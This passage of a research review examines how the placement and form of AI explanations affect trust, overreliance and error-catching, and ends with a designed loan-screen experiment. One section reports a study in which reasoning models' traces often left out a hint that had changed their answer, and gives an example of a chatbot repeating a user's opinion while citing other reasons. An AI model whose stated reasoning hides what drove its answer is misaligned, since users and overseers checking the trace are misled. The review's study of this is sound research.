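Citations might make an answer more convincing even if people rarely check them. Ding and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. People trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

Ding and colleagues showed some participants random citations taken from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, so at least some of them noticed. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust. But the only direct comparison they describe in detail found no significant difference between answers without citations (average 7.73) and answers whose random citations people had checked (7.55). Random citations therefore seem to lose their advantage once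 someone checks them.

That comparison has a weakness, because people tend to check answers they already doubt. Checking went with lower trust across the experiment, but it is unclear from the data which came first. The main analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

The random citations were also an easy test. A link taken from someone else's question is usually unrelated to the answer, and the web address alone can show this. The experiment did not include sources that are on topic but don't support the claim, which are harder to spot because readers have to open them to find out.

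In He and Liu's first experiment, the aligned sidebar was the only layout that significantly changed how much people agreed with the policy, compared with showing no sources. Few people clicked on anything, so the visible titles and extracts may have persuaded them. This was one result among many tests, and He and Liu did not report it for the second experiment. If it holds up, making sources more visible could increase an answer's influence without making people more careful.

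### Does the layout of a reasoning trace matter?

Readers can check displayed reasoning without leaving the page, but it is often long. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different display would help people find mistakes in the reasoning. They had 125 university students each check ten solutions to grade-school maths problems. One problem gives the number of six-inch tiles along two sides of a bathroom and asks for the area in square feet.

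Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, such as a faulty calculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays:

- **Plain text:** the problem, all the steps and the answer appeared as ordinary text.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps appeared one at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
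- **Interactive code:** each step was a line of simplified program code, and a panel tracked the values.
- **Interactive graph:** boxes held the quantities, and arrows showed how each one followed from the others.

The three interactive displays showed the problem and a short summary of its key numbers on the left, and the reasoning on the right. Each quantity had the same colour in both panels.

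| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students gave significantly more correct verdicts with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, and they were significantly better at finding the wrong step. Verdicts did not differ significantly among the interactive displays. Students were also slightly faster with the interactive displays, but no two displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is probably a copying error, so its claim of an overall difference in time is unreliable.

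Students rated the graph the most helpful for understanding the solution and spotting errors, and it scored highest for overall satisfaction. They rated the code display the most engaging, and interactive text was their most popular choice for studying maths in future. Plain text came last for satisfaction and future use. Between 74% and 85% of students, depending on the display, gave the two-panel layout a neutral or positive rating. Because these figures include neutral answers, they may overstate support for the layout.

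The verdict scores should be interpreted cautiously, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, so we can't tell whether the interactive displays also made people suspicious of sound reasoning. Finding the wrong step is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a lucky guess was unlikely. The displays also differed most on this test.

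The successful layouts in the experiment were side by side. Matching colours linked each number in the reasoning to its place in the problem, and buttons let students control the pace. A separate panel can therefore work well when a designer links its contents to the text they refer to. But the experiment doesn't show that the panels caused the improvement, because the interactive displays also added summaries, colours and buttons, and two of them replaced ordinary sentences with code or a diagram. To isolate the effect of placement, the researchers would have had to put the plain text beside the problem and change nothing else.

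Limiting students to one step at a time may matter less than the other features. Students did about as well with the code display, which had no such limit, as with interactive text. But with around 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

This experiment required everyone to read the reasoning, so it does not show how many people would open it on their own. In the tutoring study, 9 of 16 students never opened an explanation behind a button, which suggests that many would not. The experiment's solutions were also short and tidy, whereas a reasoning model can write pages of text with false starts and repetitions, which people might not check in full even if the display is good.

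### A trace may leave out the real reason

Reading a model's reasoning closely has limited value if the reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

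How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to check. A maths student can test each step of a solution, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model produced it. It matters more when the answer is a judgement. Suppose a university adviser tells a chatbot that she is worried about a student, then asks whether he is likely to drop out. The model might answer yes because of her remark, while its trace mentions only failed exams and unpaid tuition. She could confirm every fact in the trace without discovering that the answer repeated her own opinion.

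## Does more attention to explanations lead to better decisions?

More attention improves decisions mainly when people can use the explanation to check the AI's answer. An explanation that only makes the answer sound convincing can lead people to accept more mistakes. In the dropout experiment, people without AI experience who were given the text changed their answer to the AI's almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. More attention can also have no effect. Ward managers looked more at advice with explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions as they did without them.

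### Making people think before they accept an answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing helps people catch an AI's mistakes. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to pick, from lists of about ten options, the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how many carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

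Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing, which required people to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. A sixth had no AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
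| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who answered the same questions without the AI.

Forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This loss was smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any group did.

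Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. This claim rests on a correlation: the less people liked and trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. Average ratings differed little. When participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the average was 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones, not a significant difference. Participants did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show which is best.

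The dislike was clearer among people high in need for cognition. The forcing designs reduced their overreliance from 77% to 57%, but they trusted these designs less and were less willing to use them. Among the other participants, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%. This drop was not statistically significant, although they too found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong.

Newer studies offer mixed support for cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without adding cognitive load. But users found another set of questions, about what would happen if a step changed, more helpful, so preference again didn't match performance.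 Combining the two sets brought no extra benefit.

In a study of 373 people described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that forcing reduces overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. This fits the meal experiment, where forcing made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice.

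### Learning from an explanation without a recommendation

Forcing may also reduce overreliance without getting people to read explanations more carefully. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used learning as evidence of careful reading. Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. The AI's explanation gave a relevant fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants later answered a question that tested the same fact, without help.

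Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested one AI design. For comparison, the same people answered questions about other facts without AI and found out only whether their answers were right.

| What the AI provided | Improvement with the AI's help | Improvement on the later question | Later improvement without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 21% | 19% |
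| The same, after people gave their own answer | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation alone | 42% | 34% | 14% |

The percentages show how much people improved, on average, since a first question about the same fact, as a share of the improvement possible. All three designs helped people answer at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation helped them learn. A replication with new participants confirmed this.

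The second row is the most relevant to cognitive forcing. Asking people for their own answer first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the earlier meal experiment, but here it produced no measurable learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have thought harder about what they already knew, then simply accepted or rejected the recommendation. If so, forcing can improve some decisions even when people pay little attention to the explanation.

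Explanations without a recommendation probably worked because people had to draw the conclusion themselves. With a similar design, a university adviser might see that a student has failed exams and owes tuition, but not the prediction "will drop out". However, the AI in these experiments was always right, so we can't tell from them whether this design helps people notice errors. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other designs, so some of the difference may come from where the arrows drew people's attention.

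### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations can reduce overreliance without any forcing if they save people enough work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022; journal version 2023). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time, so following the AI blindly offered no advantage in accuracy. The explanation was the AI's path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

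| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | A path drawn on the maze reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Form of the explanation | 340, half from the first study | Less overreliance with a path on the maze than with written directions beside it |
| Visibility of the mistake | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
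| Reward for a correct answer | 114 | Less overreliance at 50 cents per maze than at 1 cent |
| Ease of the explanation and difficulty of the task | 76 | People valued explanations more when they were easier to use or the maze was harder |

These results support the idea behind the earlier inequality, that people weigh the benefit of reading against the effort. In a small maze, people could find the exit about as quickly as they could check the path. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, checking the path saved them a long search. The higher reward made finding the right answer more worth the effort.

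The second study is also close to a test of placement. The path drawn on the maze was an integrated explanation, and the written directions appeared beside the maze. The directions did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. But they were also a long list of words such as "left" and "up", which people had to translate back into moves, so most of the difference between the path and the directions may come from the format. To isolate placement, the researchers could have drawn the same path on a second copy of the maze beside the first.

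The blue path result is less practical than it seems. Only 15 people saw the path, and a system that can detect when its path crosses a wall could correct its answer instead of colouring the mistake. Mazes are also unusual because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong, whereas a chart of feature importances rarely makes a wrong prediction so obvious.

### How explanations mislead people who read them

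Placebic explanations contain no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared them with useful explanations while teaching 189 people when to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Participants worked through ten practice cases and saw the best claiming age after each answer, then took a test of ten more cases without help.

In one case, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would give this person the most benefits. The useful explanation added that the person would live long, so waiting for higher monthly payments made sense.

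| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebic (empty) ones. They also made smaller errors than people given no explanations, but that difference was not quite significant. They earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or placebic.

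People were no more satisfied with the practice when they got placebic explanations than when they got none, so this experiment provides no evidence that the explanations were reassuring. Other studies that Shymanski and colleagues review did find that empty explanations raised trust or agreement. The pension experiment can show that satisfaction ratings fail to detect an empty explanation, but it cannot show that such explanations persuade people to accept wrong advice, because it gave them only after people had answered.

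#### Good reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can also be informative and still support a wrong answer. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw highlights that other people had made to explain the answers, and others saw either written explanations or highlights from standard explanation methods.

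People found the highlights made by humans more helpful than the automatic ones, but performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse. The AI was wrong half the time, so distrusting it was an advantage, and this correlation may be weaker or even reverse with a more accurate system. The correlation also doesn't establish that satisfaction caused the mistakes.

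According to *VArify* (2026), one study found that even experts in knowledge graphs, which represent facts as networks, could trust wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations.

#### Answers to questions the explanation can't answer

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* calls an explanation "leaky" when reading it correctly depends on details it hides. In its interviews, nine people examined three explanations of a credit decision. One was a set of curves showing how the prediction would change if a single input changed. All nine used these curves to judge which inputs had mattered most to the current decision, although the curves don't show that.

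An experiment with 316 people then tested how common the problem is. Each person answered ten questions, six of which could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People given only a brief note on how to read the explanation recognised 28.7% of these questions when they had a feature-importance chart and 16.4% when they had the curves. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the chart.

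Showing several explanations side by side did not solve the problem in the interviews, because people tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. In the experiment, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show, and then offered one that could, raised recognition to 65.7% for the chart and 60.6% for the curves. Part of this gain may come from learning that "cannot tell" is often the right response, since people had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each practice case. The experiment measured understanding, so we don't know how often the misreadings would have led to worse decisions.

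An adviser could easily make a similar mistake. If a chart shows that unpaid tuition contributed to a prediction that a student will drop out, she may conclude that helping the student pay would prevent it. But the chart explains why the model made its prediction, and she would need a what-if explanation to support her conclusion. Even that might only show how the model's prediction would change, not what the student would do.

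### Does the explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that it matters less whether they accurately describe how the AI reached that answer.

They compare two explanations that both highlight words in a text. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted source, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may conclude that the film was terrible. The highlights look equally convincing, but only those in the first example let the reader check the answer quickly.

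Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. They counted a result as a success if a person and an AI together did better than either alone. All five results where people could check the answer were successes, as were three of the other 24. But in those three, people and AIs together had also succeeded when the AI gave only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations.

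The pattern is striking, but deciding whether an explanation lets users check the AI's answer takes some judgement, and the two researchers already knew the results when they sorted the studies. The experiments described above are a further test, and most fit the pattern.

The maze results fit well if **the check must also take less effort than doing the task alone**. A highlighted path allows a check in a small maze too, but there it did not reduce overreliance. This condition can also explain the meal experiment. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have noticed that one was missing, but only by studying the photo, which was most of the work of finding the ingredient themselves.

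The question-answering experiment by Pafla and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the argument. The answers were in the text, as in the Einstein example, so highlights could have made checking easier, but the highlights did not significantly improve performance. Perhaps the texts were short enough to read anyway, or the highlights were too scattered to lead people to the answer. The learning experiments don't test the argument, because the design that worked had no recommendation to verify.

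#### Evidence compared with explanations

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the argument by comparing explanations with evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help with fact-checking, on claims where the AI was relatively unsure. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. No other kind of help both raised accuracy when the AI was right and avoided measurable harm when it was wrong.

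In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Both relevant passages and AI-written explanations made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI less when they had the passages and more when they had the explanations, and this greater reliance was associated with missing more of the AI's errors.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar result from a large preregistered experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. Overreliance was lower when the answers cited sources or when an explanation of a wrong answer contained visible inconsistencies.

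These findings extend the maze result to work tasks, but they don't mean that evidence always helps. Many people never open a source, as the citation studies showed. Evidence on the screen can also be selective, so a passage that seems to settle a question may omit a later correction.

#### When nobody can check yet

People cannot verify many predictions before they have to act on them. The adviser can confirm that a student owes tuition, but not that he will drop out next year. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes also depend on chance and on facts missing from the data.

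An explanation may still expose a serious flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt it. Similarly, the adviser might notice that a prediction depends on a tuition record from before the student paid. This is a useful check on the input, but an up-to-date record would not make the prediction right.

Overreliance is also harder to define in such cases. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Most experiments would count following that wrong answer as overreliance. Fok and Weld suggest asking instead whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better.

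### Why a more visible explanation can do harm

Better placement may get more people to read an explanation, but whether it improves their decisions depends on whether it helps them judge when the AI is right. Suppose an adviser and the AI disagree about 100 students, and each is right about 50 of them. Without reading the explanation, she switches to the AI's answer 40% of the time. A persuasive explanation raises this to 70%, whether the AI is right or wrong. A checkable explanation raises it to 80% when the AI is right and lowers it to 20% when the AI is wrong.

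Now suppose that moving the explanation into the student's data table increases the share she reads from 30% to 80%.

| | She reads 30% | She reads 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive explanation: wrong AI answers accepted | 49% | 64% |
| Persuasive explanation: correct final decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Checkable explanation: wrong AI answers accepted | 34% | 24% |
| Checkable explanation: correct final decisions | 59 | 74 |

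The numbers are invented, but they show how the same improvement in placement can either increase or reduce overreliance. If the AI were right in most of the disagreements, the persuasive explanation would improve her accuracy too. She would do even better by following the AI every time, without reading anything.

The evidence for this effect of placement is indirect, because none of the studies above moved a persuasive explanation closer to an output and measured whether users made more mistakes. The closest evidence of harm comes from two experiments in earlier sections. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate diagnoses overall, and three radiologists made more errors on healthy x-rays when a box marked the wrong place. The maze study is evidence against the effect, because drawing the path on the maze made errors easier to see.

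The same integrated explanation can help with one question and mislead on another. If the tuition row turns red, the adviser can immediately check whether the record is current. But if she takes the colour to mean that paying the debt would keep the student enrolled, the row could mislead her more often than a distant chart would, because she is more likely to see it.

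## How can a designer choose a layout and test it?

A designer can place each piece of an explanation according to what the user needs to do with it, then test the layout by planting errors that the explanation exposes and counting how many users catch them. Published design principles offer more help with how much information to show than with where to put it. The main ones are based on literature reviews, surveys and interviews rather than experiments that compared layouts.

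### What published principles recommend

Chromik and Butz (2021), in *Human-XAI Interaction*, reviewed 91 publications and drew four principles from them: add reasons in plain language to charts, let users ask for more detail, offer several kinds of explanation, and adapt explanations to the user. They saw these patterns in other people's designs. Offering several kinds of explanation can make a screen denser.

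One study in their review is relevant to designers who plan to colour form fields. Over several days, Das and colleagues gave chess players feedback on their intended moves. The players improved when highlights on the board came with written reasons, but not when they saw the highlights alone.

*XAIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a framework for AI explanations in augmented reality, in which glasses add digital information to the wearer's view. It recommends embedding an explanation in the surroundings if it fits there, such as an icon on a book that shows why the reader might like it, and otherwise using a separate window. However, four of the 12 experts consulted suggested removing the explanation's location from the framework, because designers have to decide on it together with the rest of the interface.

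Xu and colleagues also surveyed 506 people about imagined situations, such as getting music recommendations while brushing their teeth. Only 13.8% wanted explanations all the time, and 63.4% wanted them only when they needed them. People may want explanations more often when a loan depends on the answer. Nine of ten designers changed their designs after reading the framework, and 12 people then tried a system based on the designers' proposals. These tests can show that the framework is useful and the system usable, but not that embedding explanations works better than putting them in a separate window.

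*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends layers of detail and filters that select information by its relevance to the user's decision rather than its weight in the model. The researchers interviewed six AI experts, and interviewed and observed six nursing staff, who tolerated more detail on quiet evening shifts than at busy times. They drew example screens but did not test them with users. They also warn that hiding detail to reduce cognitive load may conceal a caveat that a professional needs.

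| Source | Advice on placement | Advice on amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and Butz | No general rule | Start simple and allow follow-up questions | Literature review |
| Xu and colleagues | Embed where the content fits | Give a short reason first and more on request | Literature, preference survey and expert workshops |
| *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* | No general rule | Use layers and filter by relevance | Theory, interviews and observation |

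Placement gets little attention in the wider literature too. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 principles from 35 papers. Only eight were about presentation, which covers language and images as well as placement, and four were about cognitive load. Nineteen of the papers drew at least partly on user studies, but a user study can consist of interviews alone.

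### What have evaluations examined?

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* surveys 100 articles containing 121 user studies, with searches that ended in early 2024. It sorts explanation interfaces by interactivity, medium (such as text or graphics) and type (such as dashboard or chatbot). It does not sort them by where the explanation appears relative to the output, so we can't tell from it how many studies used integrated explanations.

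The survey counts 126 measurements of explanations themselves. Researchers measured usefulness 14 times and satisfaction ten times, but clicks on explanations only five times, time spent on them four times, and whether people were aware of them three times. Two studies used eye trackers. These counts suggest that researchers ask people what they think of an explanation more often than they check whether anyone read it. They don't show how often researchers measured accuracy, because the survey largely leaves out effects on decisions.

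### Redesigning a loan screen

Suppose a loan officer sees a risk score of 68, twenty fields about the applicant, and a panel with twelve reasons for the score. The bank normally refuses applications that score above 60. An average applicant scores 50. This applicant's debt payments add 14 points, missed payments add 9, and a short time in the current job adds 5. Nine smaller factors together subtract 10.

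The designer can start by deleting any sentence in the panel that only repeats a field. The rest could go in three places:

| Information | Where it goes | Reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record and date that the model used, for the three largest factors | On the fields | The officer can compare the record with the application immediately | The notes draw attention away from the other 17 fields |
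| Points for the three largest factors, and one total for the other nine | In a panel that highlights the matching field | The officer can compare the factors with each other | He may read only the first bar, or never look at the panel |
| Points for each of the nine smaller factors | Opens on request | They rarely change the decision | One of them may rest on a wrong record |
| A new score after correcting a record | Opens on request, from the field | The officer needs it only when he finds an error | He may take a lower score as proof that the applicant will repay |

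The note on a field needs to contain something the officer can check. If the application lists no missed payments, the note "Model used: 2 missed payments, record from March" reveals the conflict at once. A red field would show only that missed payments mattered.

The officer can't just subtract the 9 points for missed payments to get a corrected score of 59, because correcting that input may change the score by a different amount. The system has to run the model again with the corrected record.

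The panel needs the total for the nine smaller factors because the three largest alone would suggest a score of 78. But a single total can hide a factor that deserves attention. The designer could show a small factor by default when its record is more than a year old, which follows the advice to filter by relevance rather than weight.

Adding more controls to the panel could slow users down. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies, found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI, but took longer to use. Results on cognitive load conflicted. Highlighting the matching field is probably enough here.

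The full list of twelve factors should remain available, since the bank may need it for an audit. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan needs a simpler explanation, which the officer could open from the same place.

The new screen is only slightly less dense than the old one. It shows 28 pieces of information by default instead of 33, counting the score, the fields, the three notes, the three bars and the total. If the redesign helps, it will probably be mainly because the officer searches and reads less. But comparing the two screens could not confirm this, because they differ in placement, links, length and content.

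### Separating location, anchoring and density

An experiment could vary location, anchoring and density separately. Participants would review 20 loan applications, each with a risk score and an explanation. Each application would have four boxes of five fields, covering personal details, income, debts and credit history.

| Property | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Each reason appears inside the box it concerns | The same reasons appear in a panel beside the boxes, under the same four headings |
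| Anchoring | A number on each reason matches a number on the exact field | No numbers |
| Density | The three most important reasons | Those three and nine more |

Combining these properties gives eight versions, and each person would see only one. The boxes are necessary because a reason placed inside a single field is anchored automatically, so without them the designer could not vary location and anchoring separately. The numbers would always be visible, so nobody would have to move the mouse to find them.

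The score would be right for 14 applications and wrong for six. Experienced loan officers would agree on the right decision for each application in advance, because repayment depends partly on luck. In three of the six wrong cases, the explanation would expose the error by citing a record that conflicts with a field. In the other three, the explanation would match the fields and not reveal the error. Those three cases would show whether a layout makes people trust the system more when they can't catch its mistake.

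The first conflict should involve one of the three reasons that appear in every version. Otherwise the short version would fail simply because it left the reason out. The two later conflicts could involve smaller factors that only the long version lists, which would measure how much harm it does to leave them out.

A designer would also do best to save the first conflict for the 15th application. Attention to explanations faded quickly in the tutoring study, so a conflict in the first application would mostly measure curiosity about a new screen.

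### A measure for each stage

| Stage | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the explanation | Whether people's eyes reach it, and whether they remember afterwards that the screen gave reasons | A glance is not reading, and memory is unreliable |
| Reading it | Whether people report the first conflict with a "wrong record" button | Some may see the conflict and not report it |
| Understanding it | Questions about a new application at the end, including some that the explanation can't answer | People may read more carefully when they face a test |
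| Using it | How often people follow the score when it is right and when it is wrong | It doesn't reveal what each person thought beforehand |
| Deciding better | Correct decisions and time per application | An average can hide a rise in one kind of error |

Whether users report the conflict is the best main measure because it means the same thing in every layout. The meaning of gaze data varies by layout. When the explanation is inside the box, an eye tracker may be unable to tell whether someone is looking at a field or at the reason beside it, so it could miscount reading.

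The researchers should also count reports on the 17 applications without a conflict, because a participant who reports a wrong record every time would otherwise look like a perfect reader.

Asking people for their own answer first would show how often they switch, but this kind of cognitive forcing could change how they read. The experiment doesn't need this step if the researchers assign people to versions at random, because the groups should then have similar opinions on average. A ninth group could review the applications without a score or explanation to show what people decide on their own.

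### How measurement changes behaviour

**An attention check can make people read later explanations more carefully.** Someone who finds a hidden instruction in one explanation learns that the researchers may be testing them, and may search the next ones for more tricks. A planted conflict has the same problem, so only the first one should count as the main result. The two later conflicts are still useful, but participants may already be suspicious by then.

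A conflict between records is also more natural than the hidden instruction in the dropout experiment, because a loan officer who finds a wrong record has a good reason to report it. The "wrong record" button may itself encourage people to look for errors. But it would appear in every version, so it shouldn't favour one layout unless it encourages people more in some layouts than in others.

Researchers often exclude people who fail attention checks. This makes sense when the check is in the task instructions, since someone who never read them may not know what to do. But if the check is in the explanation, excluding people who fail it removes those who skip explanations, so every layout will seem to be read more than it is.

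Eye tracking can change behaviour because people know someone is recording their gaze. They may read more dutifully, sit still or avoid looking away from the screen. Telling them the study is about loan decisions rather than explanations may help, but they will still know about the camera.

The researchers could record the gaze of a randomly chosen quarter of participants and check whether they report the first conflict at a different rate from the others. If 40% of the recorded group report it and 20% of the rest do, recording has probably changed how people read. With so few people recorded, the comparison could miss a modest effect.

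### How many participants would it take?

In the dropout experiment, 13% of participants followed the hidden instruction. Suppose the same share notice the planted conflict when the explanation is beside the fields, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25% when it is inside the boxes. The number of people needed in each group is:

**n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

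Here p₁ is 0.13, p₂ is 0.25, and p̄ is their average, 0.19. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, so if the layouts were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

The first product in the brackets is about 1.09 and the second is about 0.46. The square of their sum is about 2.40, and dividing that by 0.12² gives 166.4. The researchers would therefore need **167 people per group**, or 334 in total.

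A designer can also test anchoring and density with the same participants, because half of them see each version of every property. Eight layouts with 42 people each, plus 42 people in the group without a score, would require 378 people. Three separate experiments would require about 1,000.

This smaller sample is enough only to measure the average effect of each property. A designer may also want to know whether integration stops helping when there are twelve reasons instead of three. Detecting a 12-point difference in the benefit of integration between those two cases would require roughly four times as many people, or more than 1,300.

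The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed percentages:

| People who notice beside the fields | People who notice inside the boxes | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 25% | 167 |
| 13% | 19% | 585 |
| 30% | 42% | 250 |

The 13% is a shaky starting point, because it comes from a very well-hidden instruction. A small pilot study could provide a better figure.

Most existing studies would be too small for this purpose. In the survey of 121 user studies, 81 had fewer than 100 participants. With 50 people in each of two groups, an experiment would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 25%.

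Finding several hundred loan officers would be difficult, so researchers could run the full experiment with online participants and then test the two most promising layouts with officers at work. A bank could test its officers with training cases, so that no real applicant is refused a loan because of a planted error.
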